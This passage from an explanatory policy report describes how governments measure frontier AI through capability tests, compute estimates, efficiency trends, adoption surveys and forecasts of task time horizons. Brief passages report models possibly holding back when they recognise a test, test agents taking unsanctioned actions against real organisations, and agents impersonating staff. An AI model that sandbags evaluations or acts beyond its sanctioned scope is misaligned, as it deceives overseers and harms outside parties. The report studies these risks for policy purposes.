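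Test results have also changed government advice. After the Zero Energy test, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments and said assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. TRT Haber reported that the prime minister had the findings before his speech on AI the previous day. By then OpenAI had been selling GPT-6.2 Astra for two weeks, with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested. The advice could help organisations prepare, but it came too late to affect the release.

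### What a result can support

In the o1 test, the institutes acknowledged that a failed task proves little about a model's abilities. The early version they received had trouble using tools, so staff adapted their software to help it recover from errors, and AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of the model's abilities. Testers also spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, and a determined attacker could spend more. In the 2026 tests, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

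More effort at elicitation reduces this problem, but scores will be too high if staff adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring. The institutes therefore first tuned their software for Sonnet on a separate set of tasks (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They tuned it mainly for the two Sonnet versions, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage. They accepted the risk of exaggerating the new model's lead because they wanted to find out whether it was more dangerous than the others.

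Models may also behave differently in a test. A model that recognises a test may hold back and score below its real ability. In 2024, AISI raised the related worry that someone might manipulate a future system so that it failed particular tasks. A model that treats everything as an exercise might also do things it would avoid elsewhere. Tests also carry risks of their own. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI said it could not be certain how far the agents had believed they were in a fictional scenario. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring AISI added before resuming.

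Even an accurate measure of a model's abilities doesn't predict how much harm it will cause. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI reports that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but did not cause a catastrophe when it was released. The sceptics are right that a high score doesn't show what attackers will do. But the lack of a catastrophe soon after a release is also weak evidence of safety, because public versions have safeguards and criminals need time to learn new tools.

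Simple tests of safeguards have a similar weakness. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic researchers argued in November 2026 that counting how often a model refuses a single harmful request may miss what happens in a long conversation. A user can gradually change the context until the model answers something it would have refused at the start.

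For these reasons, AISI does not certify models as either safe or unsafe. The reports on Sonnet and o1 state that readers should not take the results as a sign of whether a model is safe or fit for release. AISI can tell a minister whether a model completed a particular attack under particular conditions, and how other models did. The minister still has to judge how likely an attack is, how much damage it would do and whether the model's benefits are worth the risk.

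### Testing across a model's life

Testing more than once can reduce these limits. In its early lessons, AISI said it would be better to test a model at intervals throughout its life. Testers would return when a model passed the previous best during training, when the developer updated it or connected it to new tools, and when outsiders found a new way to get more out of it or get around its safeguards, even if the model itself had not changed.

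The two Mythos Preview results support this approach. Anthropic had not launched a new model between them, but AISI had to revise its view of what Mythos Preview could do. If AISI had tested it only once, in April, the government's estimate would have been out of date within weeks.

Testing at intervals would take much more staff time and require developers to give access long before a release. AISI now has a stronger reason to ask for early access. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

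## How can a government track compute, algorithms and use, and how reliable is the result?

Testers need a developer's agreement to see a model before release, but officials can often estimate how much compute went into it without asking, because outsiders can see much of the developer's chip purchases, data centers and electricity supply. Training methods are not visible from outside, so researchers infer improvements in them from the performance of finished models. To learn how people use AI, officials mostly have to ask them.

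### Estimating compute

Four numbers are enough to estimate the compute in a training run. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues multiply them together:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × training time in seconds

Chips in a large training run never reach their advertised speed, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts their typical speed at 30% to 50% of the advertised figure.

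Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 35% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is nearly three times the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a run. An official who didn't know the share achieved, and allowed for anything from 30% to 50%, would get between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10^26, all above the reporting level. A wrong chip count could matter more. If the company had used only a third of those chips for the run and the rest to serve customers, the total would be 0.9 × 10^26 and the company would not have had to report.

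Another method is to count the operations directly. For each token of training text, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The total is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with a trillion parameters and 45 trillion tokens of training text would also need 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the details, because the calculation doesn't require guessing how fast the chips ran. But the leading developers often keep a model's size and training data secret.

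When almost nothing about a model is public, Epoch AI estimates its compute from its test scores. It plots the scores of models whose compute is known, and uses the plot to estimate how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. These estimates fill gaps in a database, but they can't be used to check whether more compute produces better models, because they already assume that it does. Epoch AI tells users to leave them out of any such analysis.

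Epoch AI grades its estimates by their margin of error at 90% confidence. The best are within a factor of 3, the middle grade within a factor of 10 and the worst within a factor of 31. Its figure for GPT-4 is in the worst grade because it rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. For the invented run, the worst grade would mean anything from 9 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^27 FLOP, or from less than a tenth of Biden's reporting level to more than eighty times that level. An estimate this uncertain can still be used in a chart covering ten years of enormous growth, but not to decide whether one company has broken a rule.

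### Where the numbers come from

Some companies disclose part of the information. Crusoe, which builds data centres, published the power capacity and number of chips at the site OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, and Elon Musk has posted about the size of his company's Colossus centres. But companies choose what to publish, and they rarely say how many of the chips were used for a single model.

Satellite images fill some of the gaps, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. AI chips give off so much heat that a modern AI data centre usually has rows of cooling units around it or on its roof. Researchers count the units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the computing equipment draws. They then divide by the power needed per chip, including its share of the server around it, to get the number of chips. If the 100,000 chips in the invented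 run were like Nvidia's H100, which draws 700 watts, they and the rest of the computing equipment would draw about 145 megawatts. Someone who saw cooling for 145 megawatts could then estimate that there were about 100,000 chips, as long as they had the type of chip right.

Building permits provide a check, since a company usually has to register its diesel backup generators with the local authority. Epoch AI's six sources for Abilene put each building at 139 to 190 megawatts.

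The estimates are fairly good for individual buildings. Epoch AI's cooling estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures it could compare them with, although it had adjusted its method using some of those figures. It has also made larger mistakes. It once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

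Coverage is a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, and that the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. Even for a site it has measured well, Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using the chips, and a photograph can't show whether the company is using them to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

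Chip sales data cover more of the world, but in less detail. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The compute in those shipments doubled because the newer chips are more powerful, so counting chips alone would have understated the growth. Sales data show how much compute a company or country could use, but not what it uses it for.

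A reporting rule can give officials all four numbers for a named run, which no outside source can do. The Biden order included such a rule, and the EU has its own notification duty. The reporting threshold is hard to set. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, which may be more than a small office can follow. If officials raise the threshold to keep the number down, they may miss capable models that better methods allow developers to train with less compute.

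### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

If developers can match last year's performance with a third of last year's compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Researchers often multiply this gain by the compute actually used to get "effective compute", the amount the old methods would have needed for the same performance.

The most widely used estimate of algorithmic progress is a gain of about three times a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They then fitted a formula that relates each model's errors to its size, the amount of text it was trained on, and a date term that captures how much better later models did with the same resources. They found that the compute needed for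 a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 5.3 times.

The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through a problem, and which has produced much of the recent progress.

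*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year, based on the price of using models. The price of a fixed level of performance on a benchmark fell by a factor of five to ten a year, and the researchers removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware to isolate the effect of better methods. The agreement between the estimates is only limited reassurance, because prices mostly reflect the cost of running models, which could fall at a different rate from the cost of training them.

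In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the figure at about six times a year. They were dealing with a problem that also troubles AISI's testers, that models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark. Their solution was to combine 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

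where *k* is how much capability a developer gains by using more compute, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods. (The logarithm is the natural one.) If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of *e* to the power Δ*b*/*k*. Among the most capable models, Δ*b* was 0.297 a year. With *k* at 0.168, the factor is *e*^1.77, or about six.

The weak point is *k*. The researchers needed models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute to measure it, and they had enough data for only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of four times a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives twenty. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out, so their full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50. The central figure of six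 therefore depends heavily on twelve models from one company.

Other recent estimates are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the data are averaged, and forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who had worked on both of the academic estimates, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He found published ranges from 1.1 to 300 times a year, called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gave his own best guess as 10, with a range from 2 to 50.

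He still thought "several times a year" was safe to say, because researchers using different methods had all found fast progress. That seems right, so an official can rely on efficiency rising quickly, but should be wary of a chart that shows it exactly tripling each year.

### How the uncertainty compounds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year (5 × 3). If efficiency rises sixfold each year, effective compute grows about 30-fold.

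A minister may care more about how soon smaller developers can catch up. Hardware also gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so the cost of matching a given model falls each year by a factor of 1.3 times the efficiency gain. The last column below shows how long that cost takes to fall to a fiftieth of its starting level. The top and bottom rows use the two ends of the December 2025 range.

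| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute, one year | Growth in effective compute, three years | Time until the cost falls to a fiftieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 5 times | 125 times | 15 years |
| 3 times | 15 times | 3,375 times | 2.9 years |
| 6 times | 30 times | 27,000 times | 1.9 years |
| 50 times | 250 times | 15.6 million times | 11 months |

The two middle estimates differ by a factor of two after one year and by a factor of eight after three. Most of this uncertainty comes from how researchers measure *k*, so if the rate is too low, it is too low in every year of the forecast, and the errors don't cancel out as random yearly errors might.

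The minister can still make some decisions with figures this rough. She should start replacing old public computer systems now whether a cheap version of a dangerous ability is eleven months or two to three years away, because that work is slow. If it is eleven months away, she will also need something to cover the gap, such as better monitoring of attacks on hospitals. She would wait only if she believed the estimate in the top row, which is hard to reconcile with how fast the compute needed for a given performance has fallen.

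Multiplying the two growth rates may also mislead, because they may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested methods at different scales and found that most innovations helped only a little. Most of the gains in its reconstruction came from a few that help more as developers use more compute. Anson Ho's review cites an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds for modern runs, which are billions of times larger, part of the gain credited to better methods is the result of more compute. A small developer with little compute would then gain less from new methods than a large one, and the times in the last column would be too short.

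However, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. This may be partly because well-funded companies give models away, so small developers don't have to pay for the training. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation, which avoids most of the original cost. In one early case, a distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed about 3% of its training compute. For a minister worried about who will have an ability, how quickly free models have caught up in the past is probably a better guide than the cost calculation.

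Better methods also make fixed reporting levels less effective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitors will have to cover ever smaller amounts of compute to detect models of the same ability. With efficiency tripling each year, a developer could match the hypothetical run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP after three years with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the level in the Biden order. A rule fixed at 10^26 FLOP would therefore cover more models every year and still miss some as capable as those it was written for.

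### Surveys of use

In one of the AI Security Institute's own surveys, 33% of respondents said they had used AI in the past year for companionship, emotional support or social interaction (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). The survey covered 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census. Eight percent used AI this way every week and a further 4% every day. Most of them used general assistants such as ChatGPT, not apps designed for companionship. With a sample of this size, the margin of sampling error is about two percentage points either way for the 33% figure and about one for the 4% figure.

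That is precise enough to detect a change. If AISI asked the question again in the same words a year later and found 6% using AI this way every day, the change would probably not be due to chance.

The US Census Bureau has changed how it asks firms about their use of AI. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey has included a question on this every two weeks since September 2023 and gets about 20,000 answers each round. Until the autumn of 2025, it asked whether the firm used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about use in "any of its business functions", which would also cover tasks such as drafting emails.

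*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the US Federal Reserve, reports that the old measure of AI use rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, to just under 10%. By the end of December the new measure was at about 18%. Most of that jump came from the change in the survey question, so joining the two series would wrongly suggest that AI use had nearly doubled in three months.

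The change didn't affect all industries equally, so multiplying the old figures by a constant won't make them comparable with the new ones. Reported AI use rose by 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing, a 159% increase, and by 10.6 points in professional services such as law and accounting, a 47% increase. The new question cut the gap between them, from professional firms being nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI to less than three times. The Census Bureau had good reason to make the change, since the old wording missed much of what people do with a chatbot. Statisticians can link the old and new figures if they put both questions to similar groups for a while, much as AISI has to run new test tasks on older models.

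The new series has changed slowly so far. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of firms said they used AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 staff.

Different surveys can also give very different answers in the same month. Allen compares three from the end of 2025:

- 18% of US firms used AI (the Census Bureau's survey of firms);
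- 41% of workers used generative AI at work (a survey of individuals);
- 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that used AI (a survey of executives).

All three could be true at once. In the US, firms with 250 or more staff make up less than 1% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI most. Allen thinks the gap comes mainly from differences in whom the surveys sample and what they count. Still, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted the Census Bureau's data by employment and got 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between the first survey and the third. The rest must come from other differences, such as question wording, who answers, and perhaps pressure on executives to say that their firms use AI.

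A government should therefore choose the survey that fits the decision. Officials should look at the share of firms using AI when planning help for small businesses, and the share of workers using it when planning training. As long as the survey question stays the same, the direction of a figure over time is more reliable than its size.

### Usage data and incident records

Surveys rely on people knowing and admitting what they do. AISI has also tried measuring what developers build. It studied more than 1,000 public connectors that let AI agents use financial tools, and sorted them into five levels by how much they let an agent do on its own. From December 2024 to July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents carry out actions, such as transferring cryptocurrency, rather than only read data. This is an early sign of where the market is heading, and collecting it needs no cooperation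 from companies. But AISI did not measure how many people used the connectors or how much money the agents moved, and it did not check whether each connector did what its publisher claimed.

AI companies hold much better data on use, since every request passes through their computers. Allen notes that economists want to know how many tokens customers buy and at what price, to judge whether the huge investment in data centres can pay off, and that research on this has only begun.

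Incident records have a different weakness, because they include only incidents that somebody notices and reports. In October 2026, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff while the company Trajectory Labs was testing them. Epoch AI published a report in November saying the agents had reached no private data. A small business with no security staff might never have noticed, and a record built from public reports would then have missed the incident.

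The number of reports also rises when more people use AI and when journalists take more interest in it. Suppose reports of AI-assisted fraud double in a year in which use triples. Total harm has grown, and police need more staff, but the risk from each use has fallen by a third. Officials need survey data to distinguish growth in use from a change in the risk of each use. They also need to know whether a new reporting form or a famous case changed how often people report. Incident records are therefore better at revealing new kinds of harm than at measuring how fast a known kind is growing. A single serious case of a new kind can justify a warning or a new test.

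### When less compute made a better model

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is an exception to the rule that more compute produces a more capable model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year, although OpenAI published neither figure. Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improve by about 0.55 a year on that scale, so GPT-5 was about a year of progress ahead.

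Epoch AI explains this by a change in how OpenAI used its compute. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods that teach models to reason through problems. These improved performance so much that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same result. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that had cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training could now be matched with $20 million and $2 million. Rivals were overtaking OpenAI, and it lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one.

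Ranking models by training compute would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. AISI chose which models to test in 2024 partly by their training compute, so this example matters for testing as well as trend monitoring.

Other models besides GPT-5 departed from the pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which is growth of about 1.6 times a year at most. The compute used in the largest training runs grew five times a year over the long term, but the models with the most compute weren't always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more compute but didn't clearly beat its rivals. Estimating progress at the frontier by multiplying fivefold compute growth by threefold efficiency growth would therefore have used the wrong rate for compute and probably too low a rate for efficiency.

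AISI found something similar when it studied how well models change people's political views. Using Epoch AI's compute estimates for the companies' closed models, it found that models with more compute were more persuasive. But post-training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect than making it bigger, and small open models trained this way could rival larger, more expensive ones.

Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again once developers had learned to use the new methods at scale. It also warned that "training compute" is becoming hard to define. If a developer uses a large model to write the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one.

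Developers and users can now also use more compute when they run a model, which can improve its answers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model may solve a problem in an hour that it would get wrong in a minute, though its training compute is the same in both cases. Officials therefore need to know how much compute companies have for running models. A simple chip count can mislead here too. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute measured in operations per second had grown 2.6 times. The rates differ partly because running agents also depends on a chip's memory and on how fast chips can exchange data.

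These problems weaken the link between one model's training compute and its ability more than the link between a company's total compute and its progress. Media reports suggest that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of any released model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5. An official tracking the company's total compute would have seen growth even as the compute used to train its individual models fell. Epoch AI now tracks spending by company, and found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

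Spending figures can't show what a company's experiments produced. Estimates of efficiency depend on models that outsiders have tested, so they miss a secret method until the developer releases a model that uses it. That could take months if the company first uses the model internally, perhaps to help build the next one. Until then, public data would show a company with a lot of compute and a published model that was no longer its best, and only the company and any testers it had let in would know about the better one.

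### Decisions that need trend data

Some decisions, such as how to plan electricity supply, don't depend on what any particular model can do. A data centre with 100,000 H100-type chips needs about 145 megawatts for its computing equipment and 170 to 200 megawatts for the whole site. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, it would cost about $5.5 billion to build. A government that wants to connect several such sites to the grid has to plan years ahead, and permits and satellite images can show planned sites two or three years before they open. But companies can change their plans. Epoch AI learned from a satellite image that Microsoft had paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

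Tracking compute also helps governments assess competition between countries. A tester can compare a Chinese model with an American one, but the result gives little indication of how many such models each country could train or run next year. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the AI compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. That comparison is more useful than a benchmark score to officials who set export controls on chips. However, it covers one site in a country where Epoch AI's data are thinner, and a shortage of chips may push developers to find more efficient methods.

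Officials can use adoption surveys to decide which industries to check first for effects on jobs. In the Census Bureau's data, about a third of professional services firms and 30% of financial firms used AI at the end of 2025, and in the survey of individuals more than 60% of workers in both industries used generative AI at work. Use can rise without anyone losing a job, and Allen stresses that adoption figures are only context for employment questions. He also cites research in which executives expected larger productivity gains and fewer jobs than their workers did. To find out who is right, a government needs employment and wage data for the same industries over several years. AISI's trends report deliberately leaves out such broad economic effects, so in the UK another body has to do that work.

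## Can repeated tests show what is coming, and how early?

AISI's own test results also provide trend data. In December 2025 it published its first public analysis of them, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 frontier models over two years. Officials who know how fast models have been improving can estimate, perhaps a year or more ahead, when one will be able to do something dangerous. In 2026, though, models kept gaining such abilities sooner than AISI's estimates implied.

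### Two years of results on one chart

The AI Security Institute normally gave each model ten attempts at each task. Staff averaged the success rates over a group of similar tasks and plotted the average against the model's release date. A line on the plot follows the best result so far. Staff based the margins of error on how much a model's scores varied from task to task, so the margins show how far the average might have differed with other tasks of the same kind. They don't allow for weak elicitation, and the institute warns that it may generally have underestimated what models can do.

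| What the AI Security Institute tested | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for an apprentice with less than a year's experience | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (third quarter of 2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person more than an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Length of cyber task that models complete unaided | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour (mid-2025) |
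| Eleven simplified tests of skills a model would need to copy itself | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |

In chemistry and biology, the institute compared models with people who had PhDs. Models overtook the experts on written biology questions in early 2024 and on advice about failed experiments in the middle of that year. In late 2024 they began to write laboratory instructions accurate enough to follow, and in mid-2025 a model first beat the experts at giving advice from photographs. Each step brought models closer to helping a beginner in the laboratory. AISI's early studies had found little sign that models helped novices more than a web search did. In a later study, people without scientific training who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval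 2.8 to 7.9). The test results through 2024 had given good reason to expect this.

Forecasting from the percentages is harder. The apprentice score rose by about 20 points a year, so at the same pace it would reach 100% in early 2028 and then couldn't rise further, whatever else models learned to do. The length of task that models can complete is more useful, because testers can in principle always write a longer task.

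The strength of safeguards doesn't follow a trend. An expert needed ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. But even among models released at about the same time, the institute found that one company's safeguards took about ten times as long to break as another's. It also found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with ability accounting for only about 10% of the variation. The amount of work the company had put in mattered most, and that can change from one release to the next. Officials can therefore try to forecast abilities, but somebody has to test the safeguards of each new model.

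Some of the trends in the report come from outside data. The most important is the gap between open models and the best closed ones, since anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model. The AI Security Institute put the gap at about four months using scores collected by the company Artificial Analysis, and at no more than eight months using results from METR, a research non-profit. The institute also used Epoch AI's estimates of the compute behind closed models, and a public benchmark to show how much better software agents perform when given good tools.

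It offered two possible reasons why the gaps differed. Developers of open models might train harder for well-known benchmarks, or their models might struggle more with long tasks. The AI Security Institute later measured the gap itself, on cyber tasks. An open-weight model did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. These results fit the second explanation. They also suggest that the gap is closing, because the institute had previously found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

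### How the doubling time shrank

To calculate a time horizon, AISI's staff first assign each cyber task the time a human expert would need. They have timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and rely on experts' estimates for the rest. They then give every task to a model, which usually succeeds less often as the tasks get longer. They use the results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. AISI put this horizon at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Staff then plot the horizons of the best models at each date and fit a curve that doubles at regular intervals.

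In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, whether it required success in 50% or 80% of attempts. In February 2026, it put the doubling time for the 80% horizon at 4.7 months. At the first rate, the tasks that models can complete become 2.8 times as long in a year, and at the second, nearly six times as long. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and reported in May that both were well above either trend. It said it couldn't yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

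The choice of starting date may explain part of the first revision. The figures in the Trends Report go back to early 2023, while the February estimate begins in late 2024, when developers began training models to reason through problems. If progress sped up then, the average rate over the whole period would be slower than the recent rate. In late 2025, officials planning for the next year would have done better with the recent rate, even though it was based on fewer models. When AISI left out any one model, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

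AISI's testing conditions probably also make progress look slower than it is. It limits each attempt at these tasks to 2.5 million tokens and gives every model the same simple tools, so that it can compare old and new models. On its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens. AISI says newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit hides more of their ability. The simple tools can hide ability too. In one experiment for the Trends Report, staff spent two weeks improving the software around a model. Its score on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate.

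By May 2026, AISI was also running out of hard tasks. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth once staff removed the token limit. To find an 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the model to start failing. If it never fails, they know only that its horizon is longer than their tasks, and the number they publish depends heavily on the shape of the curve they chose.

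### METR's longer series

AISI took the method from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed human experts on a range of tasks and estimated each model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

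METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* continues the series with over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. AISI calculated from METR's figures that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI's own estimate, based on different tasks, is a similar 4.7 months, so the speed-up is unlikely to be an accident of one set of tasks. The agreement is weaker evidence about work in general, because both organisations used the same method on many of the same models and set self-contained problems that software can mark.

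METR has reached the same limit. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which made its estimates for the best models much more precise. But on 8 May, little more than three months later, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

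METR's estimates below 16 hours are also uncertain. In a March note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in its estimates of how long each task takes humans might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. The human times may also be too long in general, because METR hires people who don't know the project, and an employee who did would often finish sooner.

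Horizons also differ between kinds of work. According to METR (2026), they are 40 to 100 times shorter (five to seven doublings) for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because models often misread what they see. METR has found similar growth rates in several fields, so officials might reasonably use the doubling time for software tasks to forecast another kind of work, but they would still have to measure the present horizon for that work.

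### Turning a trend into a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, officials can estimate when it will reach a level that worries them:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present value and the threshold. Suppose a health ministry believes that its hospitals will be in serious danger when a model can complete cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours, and the best model's horizon is now one hour. The horizon has to double three times. That would take 24 months at AISI's November rate of one doubling every 8 months, but about 14 months at its February rate of one every 4.7 months. The ministry would have ten fewer months to prepare under the February estimate, although no model had changed.

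Now suppose the testers have underestimated the best model by half, so its horizon is really two hours. Only two doublings remain, and the ministry has 16 months at the slower rate or a little over nine at the faster one. Underestimating by half always shortens the warning time by one doubling, but an error in the doubling time changes it more the further away the threshold is.

| Threshold, starting from one hour | Doublings | Months at the 8-month rate | Months at the 4.7-month rate | Months at the 4.7-month rate if the true start is two hours |
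|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 | 8 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 3 | 24 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| 64 hours | 6 | 48 | 28.2 | 23.5 |

For the two-hour threshold, a testing error of this size removes all the warning, so staff should focus on drawing out what today's best model can do. For the 64-hour threshold, the choice of doubling rate matters far more because it changes the date by 20 months, so staff would learn more by testing many models in the same way. If METR's horizons are instead 30% too high, thresholds are about half a doubling further away than they look, which gives officials roughly two extra months at 4.2 months per doubling.

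A single pre-deployment test gives much less notice. Without trend data, the ministry would have at most two weeks' notice of the first eight-hour model if testers received each model two weeks before its public release. But the test would measure a real model, while the 14-month forecast might be wrong by half a year or more.

Test results on the best closed model can also give warning of what open models will do later. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, an ability that appears in a restricted model should, within about that time, reach people who can strip out the safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, so a comparable open-weight model might appear between January and April 2027. AISI also thinks comparable abilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027, according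 to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Estimating from this gap requires no doubling time, but it does depend on the leading open developers continuing to publish their models, which the Trends Report lists among the things that could change the gap.

AISI's results allow a rough check on the formula. In mid-2025, the cyber horizon it measured was a little over an hour. "The Last Ones", its simulated company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, which is 4.3 doublings from one hour. The formula predicts that models would reach that length in spring 2028 at eight months per doubling, or in early 2027 at 4.7 months. Mythos Preview had completed the network in six of ten attempts by May 2026, earlier than either prediction.

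The comparison isn't a fair test of either rate, because AISI allowed 40 times as many tokens on the simulated network, and a multi-step attack is a different kind of task from the short challenges used to estimate the horizon. AISI had also described the eight-month figure as an upper bound and said the Trends Report wasn't a forecast. But a real attacker can use more tokens and isn't limited to the kind of task the testers chose. Officials who had planned with the eight-month rate would have been about two years late. They could allow for this by using the fastest doubling time the evidence supports and assuming the best model is already twice as capable as its score.

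### A model of how testing fails

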